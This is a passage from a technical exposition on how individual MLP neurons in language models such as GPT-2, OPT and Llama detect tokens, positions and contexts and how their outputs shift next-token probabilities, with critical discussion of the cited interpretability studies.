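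These labels depend on one student's judgment per neuron, so Geva and colleagues added a test that didn't require human judgment. They took 100 random neurons from each layer and the 50 prefixes that activated each one most, deleted a single token from each prefix, and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token had more effect than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. We'd expect this if early neurons respond to a particular last word and later ones to a topic that the rest of the passage still conveys. But attention has also mixed information from many positions into the stream by the upper layers, so any one token may matter less there, whatever the neuron detects.

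### Single words and letters

The strictest evidence for early word detectors comes from OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion weights. OPT uses ReLU, so any activation above zero can count as firing. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) ran more than 5 million tokens of prose and code through these models, mainly studying the first half of each network. They counted a neuron as detecting a token if it fired on at least 95% of that token's occurrences. The neuron qualified as a token detector if one to five such tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. This test is much stricter than finding a pattern in three of 25 top examples.

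The 66-billion-weight OPT model has 5,351 neurons that pass the strict test for token detectors. The tokens that activate one detector are usually variants of a single word, with different capitalization, endings or spacing. Llama 3.1 70B, a model of similar size, has about 2.3 million neurons, and if OPT's total is anywhere near that, token detectors make up well under 1% of it.

Many neurons in the same early layers never fired on a larger collection of over 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead, and in some layers of the 66B model they made up more than 70% of the total. Dead neurons appeared only in the first half of the network, and the layers with the most of them were also those where the remaining neurons fired most rarely.

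They suggest that this is because of how many patterns there are to detect. There are many words and short phrases, but few enough that a large model can give many of them their own neurons. Fine-grained meanings far outnumber the available neurons, so later layers have to spread them across neurons that fire often. On this view, some dead neurons may detect patterns so rare that they never appeared in 20 million tokens. The data can't distinguish these from neurons that can never fire.

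The 350-million-weight OPT model is an exception. It has no dead neurons, and its early neurons don't specialize in a few tokens. It rescales the stream after each attention and MLP layer, whereas the other OPT models rescale it before. This apparently minor design choice can therefore remove the early specialization.

GPT-2 also has single-token neurons near the input. In their 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues took the neurons that recurred across separately trained copies of the model and ran several hundred automatic tests on them. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as "contains a digit", and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label accounts for:

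share explained = 1 − [(1 − β) × σ²(no) + β × σ²(yes)] ÷ σ²

Here β is the fraction of tokens labeled "yes", σ² is the variance of the activation over all tokens, and the other two variances are computed within the "yes" and "no" groups. The result is 1 if the neuron has one fixed activation on every "yes" token and a different one on every "no" token, and 0 if the activation doesn't depend on the label.

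The most common family was neurons that each detect a single word or word piece, and these appeared mainly in the first two layers. Some of them were alphabet neurons, which respond most strongly to a letter standing alone as a token and less strongly to tokens that begin with that letter. Eighteen of the 26 English letters had an alphabet neuron.

Some neurons identify the current token, even though the embedding already does this. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons extend the embedding. A common word such as "on" often has four separate tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it. The researchers found some neurons that group these variants together and others that treat them differently.

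### Position in the text

Some early neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, regardless of what the text is about. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring the mutual information between position and firing, which is the average over all positions p of:

fₚ × log(fₚ ÷ f) + (1 − fₚ) × log((1 − fₚ) ÷ (1 − f))

In this formula, fₚ is how often the neuron fires at position p and f is how often it fires overall. A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores 0, and one that always fires in the first half of a passage and never in the second scores about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05. This threshold is low. A neuron would pass if it fired on two-thirds of the tokens in one half and one-third in the other, even though its firing could still depend heavily on the text.

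The strongest cases depend on position alone. In the second layer of the 125M OPT model, ten neurons each fire only in certain bands of positions. The bands are offset so that the ten neurons together cover every position, and none is redundant. The larger OPT models have no banded neurons like these and track position less exactly. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found position neurons concentrated in the first three layers.

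These neurons are counterexamples to the claim that every neuron detects a pattern in the text, and Voita and colleagues use them to argue that Geva's account of MLP layers is incomplete. They may arise partly from how OPT and GPT-2 handle position. Both add a learned vector for each position to the stream at the start, whereas Llama models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which builds position into attention's comparisons between tokens. But a small model that Voita and colleagues trained without position information still developed position neurons, though not banded ones, so models with RoPE could have them too.

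### Phrases and divided words

Some neurons in GPT-2 respond to the previous token, and they rely on attention to bring them information about it. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons most often in the fifth to seventh layers. One fires almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

In their 2023 study of the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing to look for neurons that detect two-word phrases. They chose 21 compounds whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound, they found many neurons in early layers that fired on the two words together and almost never when either word appeared in a different pair. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. These neurons have high recall and low precision, so the firing of any one of them is not enough to identify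 "social security".

A related task is detokenization, which means putting words back together after the tokenizer has split them. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes it as a core process that happens across a model's layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced it in Llama 2 7B by splitting words that normally have their own token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". They then checked whether the vector at the last piece came to point in nearly the same direction as the vector for the whole word. It did for "poor", with a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, but the similarity was only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

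They then copied one component's output from the run for a successful word into the run for a failed one and measured how much of the gap between the two results this closed. "Poor" and "error" end in the same piece, so the useful difference has to come from the earlier piece. For pairs like this, copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that shared the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the output of the same layer's MLP closed 53%. So attention passes on a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece at the current position. Words split into two pieces were mostly complete by the third of the model's 32 layers, and words split into six pieces by the seventh.

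The same division of labor appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but it took one to five layers in models with RoPE and five to ten in those with learned position vectors. A layer number from GPT-2 or OPT therefore doesn't reliably show where the same work happens in a Llama model. Busigin and Pinter suspect that learned position vectors make it harder for attention to pick out the previous token, but they haven't tested this.

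The experiment identifies the layer responsible but not the neurons within it. When Busigin and Pinter varied the strength of the second layer's MLP output, the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 at normal strength. They take this smoothness as evidence that the layer doesn't look up each word in a discrete way. That inference seems too strong, because scaling a layer's output scales the contributions of all its neurons together, so the change could be smooth even if each neuron had responded in an all-or-nothing way.

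### Grammar

Neurons that respond to grammar don't fit the ordering by depth. In the 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues labeled their text with a program that identifies each word's part of speech, form and role in the sentence. They found many neurons in GPT-2 that respond to negation, plurals or particular verb forms, but did not find them concentrated in any part of the network. Geva's two labels, recurring phrase and topic, could easily have hidden this, because a preference for plural nouns fits neither.

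The categories neurons detect don't always match grammar-book categories either. A neuron in the ninth layer of Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, fires on every passive verb that Gurnee and colleagues labeled in 2023, but also on neighboring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun. A neuron in the next layer fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. The second neuron may be an excellent detector of a narrower category that grammarians haven't named.

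### Topics and contexts

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "context neuron" for a neuron that responds to the kind of text in a whole passage. They searched the Pythia models for neurons that distinguish natural languages, programming languages and sources of text. They recorded activations on every token to rule out neurons that respond only to French nouns, for example, and found neurons for French, the programming language Go and United States patents, among others. They found context neurons, including those for Python code, mainly in the middle layers.

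These neurons may help the model distinguish different uses of the same token. Many programming languages have a "return" command, but one neuron in the seventh layer of Pythia 1B fires on "return" only when the code is in Go.

To see whether the models rely on such neurons, the researchers set individual ones to zero. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights and about 12,000 neurons, zeroing one neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9B model, with about 524,000 neurons, the increase was only 0.2%. Zeroing the neurons they examined in detail barely changed the error on text outside the relevant context. The small effect in the large model suggests that other neurons carry much of the same information, although the experiment doesn't identify them.

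The boundaries of these contexts can also be surprising. The French neuron fires on French names in text that isn't French, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments, the notes programmers write for human readers. A neuron that picked out hockey players' names turned out to respond to Canada.

GPT-2 has similar neurons. The 2024 study found one that fires in medical writing such as the abstracts of research papers, and separate neurons for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. Many others fire on any text that isn't in English.

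Context neurons don't have to be in the middle layers, however. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found at least 100 of them in the very first layer of GPT-2 Small and worked out how they get their information. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which compute their weights over earlier positions independently. Six of the heads in the first layer spread their attention widely over the preceding text, with only a weak preference for some tokens over others. What these six heads together contribute to a neuron's input is approximately:

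p₁ × c(token 1) + p₂ × c(token 2) + … + pₙ × c(token n)

The weights p fall slowly with distance from the current position. The number c(token) is fixed for each token and neuron. It is positive for tokens that push the neuron up and negative for tokens that push it down. This simple sum works because of how attention weights are normalized. A head scores every position, then divides each score by the total so that the weights add up to one. For these broad heads, the total varies little between ordinary texts, so Gibson could estimate it from a single sample text and treat it as a constant.

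With the totals fixed, the model's weights show which tokens raise or lower a neuron's activation, so there is no need to search a large body of text for its top examples. This reduces the risk of an interpretability illusion. One neuron's activation is raised by "favour", "whilst" and "NHS" and lowered by "color", "gotten" and "Texas", so it distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. This neuron had not been active on the sample text. Other neurons respond to code, religion or astronomy.

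Gibson compared the approximation with the six heads' actual contributions on 1,000 web texts and found a median correlation of about 0.95. The approximation was less accurate for the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of very common words. Gibson did the analysis with "the" as the current token, so it describes how these neurons respond to the surrounding text, not how the current token changes the response.

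Part of the conflict with the 2023 study comes from the models' designs. GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP in each layer, so even its first-layer neurons can receive information about the surrounding text. Pythia runs the two in parallel, so its first-layer neurons receive only the current token and can't be context neurons. The kind of context may also matter. A weighted tally of words is enough to recognize British spelling, but it barely distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Recognizing who did what takes more computation, and so probably more layers.

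### Whether each layer builds on the last

"Layered" can mean that neurons at different depths tend to detect different things, or that each layer builds its patterns from those of the layer before. There is good evidence for the first meaning. Gurnee and colleagues compared copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different starting points. They searched all layers for each neuron's closest counterpart in another copy, and it tended to be at a similar depth. Training therefore puts similar neurons at similar depths, at least when the models have the same design and training data.

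The evidence for the second meaning is weaker. In the 66B OPT model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 different tokens, yet all the layers together cover more than 10,000. Each layer mostly detects tokens that no earlier layer detected, and Voita and colleagues found the same pattern for two-token and three-token phrases. Detectors for a long list of words seem to be spread across these layers, and a detector for one word in the fourth layer doesn't obviously help a detector for a different word in the fifth.

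Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested the order of layers by deleting single layers or swapping adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models and comparing the predictions with those of the intact model. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Changes to other layers did limited damage. Overall, Lad and colleagues report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining.

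In the middle of the network, swapping two neighboring layers did less harm than deleting one. The swap should have been very damaging if each layer depended closely on the output of the one just before it, so neighboring middle layers must work partly independently. Order may still matter over longer distances, because a swap moves each layer by only one place.

### Four stages of processing

Lad and colleagues propose that the layers form four overlapping stages. They base this partly on earlier research and partly on their own measurements in models with up to 6.9 billion weights, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi families.

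| Stage | Depth | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Joining nearby tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on the previous five tokens; the first layer is essential |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Working out properties of the text | Probes for these properties improve, with little progress toward the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turning properties into candidate next tokens | Neurons appear whose output vectors favor a small set of related tokens |
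| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Removing what is no longer useful and adjusting confidence | Neurons that push sets of tokens down outnumber those that push them up |

Researchers tracked how the prediction developed by applying the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer, as if the model ended there, and comparing the result with the model's actual output. The two differed greatly through most of the first half of the layers, then converged as neurons favoring particular next tokens became common. These neurons were most numerous about 85% of the way through the model.

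On this account, the role of neurons also changes with depth. Up to about the middle layers, it makes sense to describe a neuron by the text it responds to, but in later layers the likely next token may describe it better. For example, Geva's layer-13 neuron for unfinished time ranges counts as semantic when judged by its input, but one could equally describe it as active when the next token is likely to be "pm". This would also help reconcile two findings that seem to disagree. Context neurons could be most common in the middle layers even though the last layers look topical to someone reading only their top examples, because a passage about a topic such as television has a distinctive set of likely next words.

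The stages are a hypothesis about averages. Lad and colleagues measured them on a million tokens of mixed text. They caution that the boundaries are blurred, several stages can run at once, and some kinds of token may be processed differently, for example when the model has to recall a fact. Busigin and Pinter's results support the first stage in newer models, including Llama 2. The neuron counts that support the last two stages come from older model designs with plain neurons. They may not apply to gated neurons, which could make a set of tokens more likely in one sentence and less likely in the next.

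## How a neuron's output changes the next-word probabilities

An active neuron adds a vector to the residual stream, which can change the next-word probabilities in two ways. Its direct effect is to shift the logits at the unembedding, and it can also have an indirect effect by changing what later layers add to the stream. Researchers can work out most of the direct effect from the model's weights, so a claim that a neuron "promotes" a word usually refers only to that effect.

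### The direct effect on the logits

Let u(w) be the unembedding's vector for token w, so that the token's logit is the dot product of u(w) with the final state of the stream. Split that state into one neuron's contribution, which is its activation a times its output vector v, and the rest, r. Then:

logit(w) = u(w) · (r + a × v) = u(w) · r + a × s(w), where s(w) = u(w) · v

The neuron therefore adds a × s(w) to the logit of w. The score s(w) depends only on fixed weights, so it is the same for every text. The full set of scores is the neuron's vocabulary projection, a list of about 50,000 numbers in GPT-2 and 128,000 in Llama 3.1. Sorting the list shows which tokens the neuron directly favors and which it disfavors.

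The text affects only the neuron's activation, a single number that multiplies every score. A larger positive activation widens the gaps between scores without changing their order, and a negative activation reverses the order. This reversal matters most for gated neurons, whose activations can be strongly negative, but it also occurs in GPT-2. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that neurons with negative activations were sometimes among the ten largest contributors to a GPT-2 layer's output, even though GELU, GPT-2's activation function, allows only small negative values.

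Because the order is fixed, a single neuron can't do some tasks. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. The right answers depend on the start year, while a neuron's scores for the possible answers stay the same. Each of the most important neurons they examined in one late layer favored or disfavored its own fixed set of years, by an amount that depended on the start year, and none picked out the years after that year.

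### From logits to probabilities

When a × s(w) is positive, the logit of token w rises, but its probability can still fall if other tokens' logits rise more, because the probabilities must sum to one. The 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues leaves out this exception and states that a token becomes more likely whenever a × s(w) is positive.

The softmax divides exp(logit) for each token by the sum of exp(logit) over all tokens. Adding a × s(w) to a logit multiplies the top of this fraction by exp(a × s(w)), but the sum at the bottom changes too. If p(w) is the probability of w without the neuron, then:

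new p(w) = p(w) × exp(a × s(w)) ÷ M

M is the average of exp(a × s(t)) over all tokens t, with each token weighted by its probability p(t). The probability of w rises only if exp(a × s(w)) is greater than M.

Suppose a text stops after "The company was founded in" and only three tokens can follow. Without the neuron, their logits are 2, 1 and 0. The neuron's activation is 2.

| Token | Score | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
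|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1 | 2 | 1.8 | 66.5% | 29.5% |
| 1987 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.6 | 24.5% | 65.6% |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0% | 4.9% |

The values of exp(a × s(w)) are 0.82 for "the", 4.95 for "1987" and 1 for "Paris", and their weighted average M is 1.85. Only "1987" is above the average, so it is the only word that becomes more likely. The probability of "Paris" falls by almost half even though its logit doesn't change. If the score for "Paris" had been 0.2 instead of 0, its logit would have risen by 0.4, but its probability would still have fallen, to 7.1%. With the original scores and an activation of −2, the neuron would have had the opposite effect, lowering "1987" to 5.2% and raising "the" to 85.4%.

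Although a neuron has a fixed score for each token, its effect on the token's probability also depends on what the rest of the model has contributed. If the logit of "1987" had started at −5, the same neuron with the same activation of 2 would have raised the token's probability from 0.08% to only about 0.5%.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) accounts for this by subtracting the average effect over the whole vocabulary, or over the possible answers, from a component's effect on a token. This average is a convenient approximation of the exact threshold, the weighted average M, which depends mostly on the tokens that are already likely.

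### Whether the token lists mean anything

Every vector of the right length has a vocabulary projection, even a random one, so a ranked list alone is no evidence that a neuron favors a meaningful set of words. In 2022, Geva and colleagues tested whether the lists are meaningful by taking ten output vectors from each layer of two models, the 16-layer Wikipedia model from their earlier work and the 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and noted any pattern that at least four of the tokens shared. One GPT-2 list included "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein", and another included "coffee", "tea", "burgers" and "sushi".

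In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens fit a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with a similar spread of values. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The rates for random vectors show how easily people find patterns, as Bolukbasi and colleagues saw with BERT. But the patterns students found for random vectors were poorer. In the Wikipedia model, they were all names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, patterns of meaning covered only 4% of the tokens for random vectors, compared with 24.9% for real ones.

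The comparison used only ten random vectors, so its baseline is rough. The students, who took 8.5 minutes per vector on average, also probably missed some real patterns because they had to judge rare words and word fragments without context.

The students also looked at the combined output of whole layers. Excluding patterns of punctuation and very common words, only 19.7% of the top tokens fit a pattern in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2. The sum of the neurons' contributions is therefore harder to interpret than the individual output vectors, which is a reason to examine neurons separately.

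A coherent list shows that an output vector points toward related tokens, but not that those tokens tend to come next when the neuron is active. In their 2020 study, Geva and colleagues checked this for every neuron in the Wikipedia model. For each neuron, they found the passage in the training text that activated it most and looked at whether the next word was the top word in the neuron's vocabulary projection. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5% at most.

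They compared this with 0.0004%, the rate expected from picking a word at random from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000. That baseline is too easy to beat because some words are much more common than others. Always guessing "the" would be right several percent of the time in ordinary English. A fairer baseline would pair each neuron's top word with the passage that most activates a different neuron.

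The test is also strict, however, because it requires an exact match on a single passage. Geva and colleagues found that the actual next word tended to rank higher in the lists of neurons in the upper layers. They also examined the 100 neurons whose projections were most concentrated on one word, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top word came next in at least one of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most. The top word came next in 92% of the passages for a neuron whose top word was "part" (as in "owing in large part"), and in 4% for a neuron whose top word was "jail".

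So a clear link between the pattern a neuron detects and the word it favors exists for some neurons in the upper layers, and a concentrated projection is a hint of where to look. Avrahamy and colleagues have since turned that hint into a measurement called vocabulary kurtosis. It is the average over all tokens of:

((s(w) − mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores)⁴

Because of the fourth power, kurtosis depends heavily on extreme scores. It is 3 if the scores follow a bell curve and much higher if a few tokens score far from the rest. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B that each seemed to encode a single concept. The median one had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2, and 95% in OLMo. This comparison may be partly circular, because the neurons were identified partly by the clear patterns in their projections.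 Avrahamy and colleagues also followed a later OLMo model through its training and found that kurtosis rose sharply early on, mainly in the middle and final layers, so concentrated projections are learned rather than built into the architecture.

### The "an" neuron

The best-known example of a neuron that favors a particular word comes from *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023). Miller and Neo wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an", since the choice depends on a word the model hasn't produced yet.

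The researchers had trouble finding a prompt that made the model choose "an", so they switched from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and 774 million weights. The first prompt that worked described picking a pear from a pear tree, then continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a 64% probability as the next word.

Miller and Neo first applied the unembedding to the stream after each layer, a technique known as the logit lens. They tracked the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a". Over most of the network the difference moved towards "a", the more common word, then jumped towards "an" after the MLP in layer 31 (counting from 0).

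To find out which neurons were responsible, they ran the model on a second prompt with "lemon" in place of "apple", where it prefers "a". They then copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run, one neuron at a time. Copying neuron 892 in layer 31 restored 50% of the difference between the two logits. Copying the whole layer restored 49%, so the layer's thousands of other neurons together added nothing useful.

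The neuron's vocabulary projection explains why, because its score for "an" is far above its scores for unrelated tokens and is the highest of any neuron in the model. When the neuron is active, it adds a vector pointing towards "an" to the residual stream, and the unembedding turns this into a higher logit for "an".

Miller and Neo then checked the neuron on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher its activation, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. This result is a correlation, and the causal evidence comes from one pair of prompts. Several other neurons also have fairly high scores for "an", and the model may rely on them in other sentences. GPT-2 Large is also not very good at predicting "an", which was its top prediction about 1,500 times but occurred 12,000 times.

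The next neuron Miller and Neo tried, chosen for its high score for "though", also predicted "however". They then searched for neuron-token pairs in which each was the other's best match. In the five most exclusive pairs, the neuron's activation strongly tracked the model's prediction of the token. This search was designed to find the cleanest cases in the model, and Miller and Neo say they don't know whether a high score generally means that a neuron predicts the token. Attention could predict it instead, or several neurons with lower scores could do so together.

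The neuron can raise the probability of "an" only if information about the apple reaches it. In the copying experiment, attention seemed to bring this information to the position of "picked" at layer 26. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies this step in GPT-2 Large and other models. It takes the dot product of an attention head's output with the input vectors of neurons in later layers. If the dot product is large for a "go" neuron, for example, the head pushes that neuron to fire and so helps to predict "go". Looking only at the head's own vocabulary projection could miss this contribution, because the head acts through the "go" neuron.

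### The final normalization

The derivation above left out a step. Just before the unembedding, nearly all models rescale the stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Everything except the division can be absorbed into the unembedding. The neuron's contribution to the logit of w then becomes:

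a × s(w) ÷ σ

Dividing every score by the same σ doesn't change the order of the list. But σ depends on the whole stream, including the neuron's own contribution, so removing the neuron changes σ and rescales what every other component has added.

The usual shortcut, direct logit attribution, ignores this by keeping σ at its original value. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error. They calculated the exact direct effect by subtracting a component's output from the final stream and recomputing σ. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the shortcut's error averaged 49% of the size of the true effect. They then replaced σ with a constant throughout the model and briefly trained the model to adapt, which reduced accuracy only slightly. In this version the error was zero, as expected from the algebra.

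The error for neurons is probably much smaller, because one neuron usually adds far less to the stream than an attention head and so barely changes σ. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) supports this by comparing each neuron's effect when σ can change with its effect when σ is held fixed. The difference was not significant for 100 random neurons, but it was large for six specially chosen neurons that affect the model's confidence. The vocabulary projection reveals little about what these six neurons do.

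Leaving out the learned weights and the subtraction, as Geva and colleagues did in 2022, also affects the results. When they passed GPT-2's output vectors through a normalization step before projecting them, the new lists of top 30 tokens overlapped with the old ones by 64.5% on average. Individual words on such a list may therefore depend on the method, even if the list's general theme does not.

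### Early layers and the output's coordinates

Vocabulary projection applies the model's last matrix to vectors that a neuron may have output dozens of layers earlier. Geva and colleagues said in 2020 that they had "naïvely" assumed that all layers represent words along the same directions. They suggested that this assumption fails in the lower layers, which would explain why the agreement rate there was close to zero.

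The direct effect of an early neuron can be calculated the same way, since its output stays in the sum. But that effect may have little to do with the neuron's function. If the neuron writes a vector for a later layer to use, the vector's dot products with the unembedding could be small or accidental, and the later layer may cancel them.

The logit lens has the same problem when researchers apply it to the stream in an early layer. A variant called the tuned lens is meant to correct this by training a separate transformation for each layer, which brings the stream closer to its final form before the unembedding. For a neuron's output vector v, the score becomes u(w) · (Tv), where T is the matrix for that layer. Because T is trained to match the model's final prediction, it includes the typical effects of later layers. The score therefore estimates a vector's usual effect on the final prediction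 instead of measuring its exact direct effect. T is also trained on complete states of the stream, so it may be inaccurate for the small part that a single neuron contributes.

The students in the 2022 study found readable lists in every layer, even the first. One likely reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. In the first layers, the stream is still mostly the current token's embedding. A first-layer neuron whose list contained coffee, tea and soda might therefore be marking the current word as a drink rather than predicting that a drink comes next, and the projection would give the same list in either case.

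Avrahamy and colleagues chose which layers to study with this in mind. In Gemma 2, which also shares one matrix, they used layer 4 as well as layer 18. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, they used layers 18 and 22 of 32, where the stream is better aligned with the unembedding.

### Effects that pass through later layers

The vocabulary projection leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers. It also covers only the next-token prediction at the neuron's own position. A neuron that fires on "apple" can change the logits after "picked" only if attention carries its output to that position.

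For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues measured how much each whole MLP layer contributes directly to the logits and how much it contributes through later MLP layers. They recorded the layer's output on a version of the prompt where the start year ended in 01, then substituted this output on one route at a time. The table gives the drop in performance for each route, with the model's 12 layers numbered from 0.

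| MLP layer | Direct route | Through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 11 is the last layer, so it can affect the next-word probabilities only directly. Layer 8 is two-thirds of the way through the model, and most of its effect is indirect, through later layers. Its vocabulary projection alone would be misleading, because it shows no general preference for years after the start year, even though the layer clearly matters for choosing them.

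A component's direct and indirect effects can also work against each other. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examines how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. It compares direct and total effects for the 45 components with the largest direct effects. The total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat" and was much smaller than the direct effect for the top two components. In principle, an indirect effect could cancel the direct one completely, or outweigh it and give the total effect the opposite sign.

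Both studies examined components much larger than a neuron, but the "an" neuron may show the same thing. According to the logit lens, the MLP in layer 31 accounts for nearly all of the choice of "an", yet restoring its output in the lemon run recovered only half of the difference. Miller and Neo suspect that a later MLP layer, still responding to the lemon, pushed the prediction back towards "a".

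The indirect effect depends on the rest of the text, so no fixed list of tokens can describe it. To measure it, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and run the remaining layers. Only neurons in the last layer have no indirect effect, apart from the change in σ.

### A token map of Llama 3.1 8B

The main advantage of working from the weights is speed. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, multiplied the weights of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by the unembedding in less than ten seconds, without running the model on any text. Looking up a token in the resulting map gives the neurons most specific to it. For "dog", one neuron in layer 26 stood out, and its other top tokens included "puppy" and the word for dog in several languages. For "California", a neuron in the last layer stood out, and it also had high scores for "Sacramento" and "LA".

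Davies decoded the up-projection weights, which are the input vectors k from the gated formula, so this map shows which tokens' directions a neuron responds to in the stream. It doesn't show which tokens the neuron makes more likely, because the neuron's output vector could point the same way as the input vector, the opposite way or somewhere unrelated.

Davies fixed the activation of the "California" neuron at different values and gave the model the prompt "I live in". The probability of "California" rose to almost 1 when the activation was strongly negative. The simplest explanation is that the neuron's output vector points away from "California". If so, a positive activation would make the word less likely, even though the map labels this the "California" neuron. For the "dog" neuron, positive values made "dog" more likely after "My favourite animal is", as its label suggests. The input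 vectors alone would not have revealed this difference between the two neurons.

Davies also found that 75.4% of the neurons had the same top token in the chat version of the model as in the original. This shows that the additional training left most input vectors close to where they were, but not that the tokens are good descriptions, because a meaningless top token would be just as likely to stay the same after small changes in the weights.

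We can't assume that a neuron's top tokens describe what activates it. As a comparison for their own method, Avrahamy and colleagues described neurons in Gemma 2 by repeatedly taking the top tokens from a projection of the gate vector and setting them aside. When they tested whether text that fit the descriptions activated the neurons, this simple approach did no better than chance. The result doesn't refute Davies's map, because they used a different model and the other input vector.

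The map also works best for common ideas that fit in a single token. A search for "Dumbledore" led Davies to a neuron for wizards in general, whereas Sherlock Holmes had a neuron of his own. Phrases of several tokens, such as "social security", have no single entry to look up. The map does provide a quick list of candidate neurons, and the experiments with "dog" and "California" confirm that at least some of them strongly raise or lower the probability of the word they are named after. Applying the same multiplication to the output vectors would take about as long and would give the scores s(w) that determine the direct effect.

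## Raising words, lowering words and changing confidence

The distribution of a neuron's token scores across the vocabulary shows what kind of change the neuron makes to the logits. One neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the logits of tokens for years between 1700 and 2050 and has almost no effect on other tokens. Another lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket. Some neurons have token lists with no theme, and a few of these change how confident the model is in its top prediction.

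### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) named three common roles for neurons. A prediction neuron raises the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years. A suppression neuron lowers the probability of a coherent set, such as tokens containing an opening bracket. A partition neuron divides the whole vocabulary in two, raising the probability of one part and lowering that of the other. In their example, the neuron makes tokens that begin with a space more likely and all other tokens less likely. A leading space usually marks a new word, so this neuron makes the model more likely to start a new word instead of continuing the current one.

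Three statistics of the scores identify these roles without anyone reading the lists. Variance measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Kurtosis, the fourth-power measure from the previous section, is high when a few tokens score far from the rest in either direction. Skew uses the third power instead:

skew = average over all tokens of ((s(w) − mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores)³

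Cubing a number preserves its sign, so skew is positive when the extreme scores are high and negative when they are low. The table shows all three statistics for hypothetical neurons in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens score 1, the rest 0 (prediction) | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| 500 tokens score −1, the rest 0 (suppression) | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
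| Half score 1, half score −1 (partition) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bell curve with the same spread as the partition neuron | 1 | 0 | 3 |

High kurtosis therefore identifies prediction and suppression neurons, and the sign of the skew distinguishes between the two. Partition neurons can be identified by their high variance, because they shift most of the vocabulary.

High kurtosis means that a few tokens stand out, but those tokens may have nothing in common. To check whether they do, Gurnee and colleagues reran their automatic tests, such as "contains a digit", on the scores instead of the activations. They report that almost all the later-layer neurons that recur across separately trained copies of the model have one of the three roles. Those recurring neurons are only about 1% of the total, so the roles may describe the other 99% less well.

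The sign of the skew is less informative in current gated models than in the plain ones Gurnee and colleagues studied, because a strongly negative activation reverses a gated neuron's effect. To tell whether such a neuron raises or lowers the probability of years in a given sentence, researchers need the sign of its activation as well as its scores.

### Whether MLP layers mainly raise or lower words

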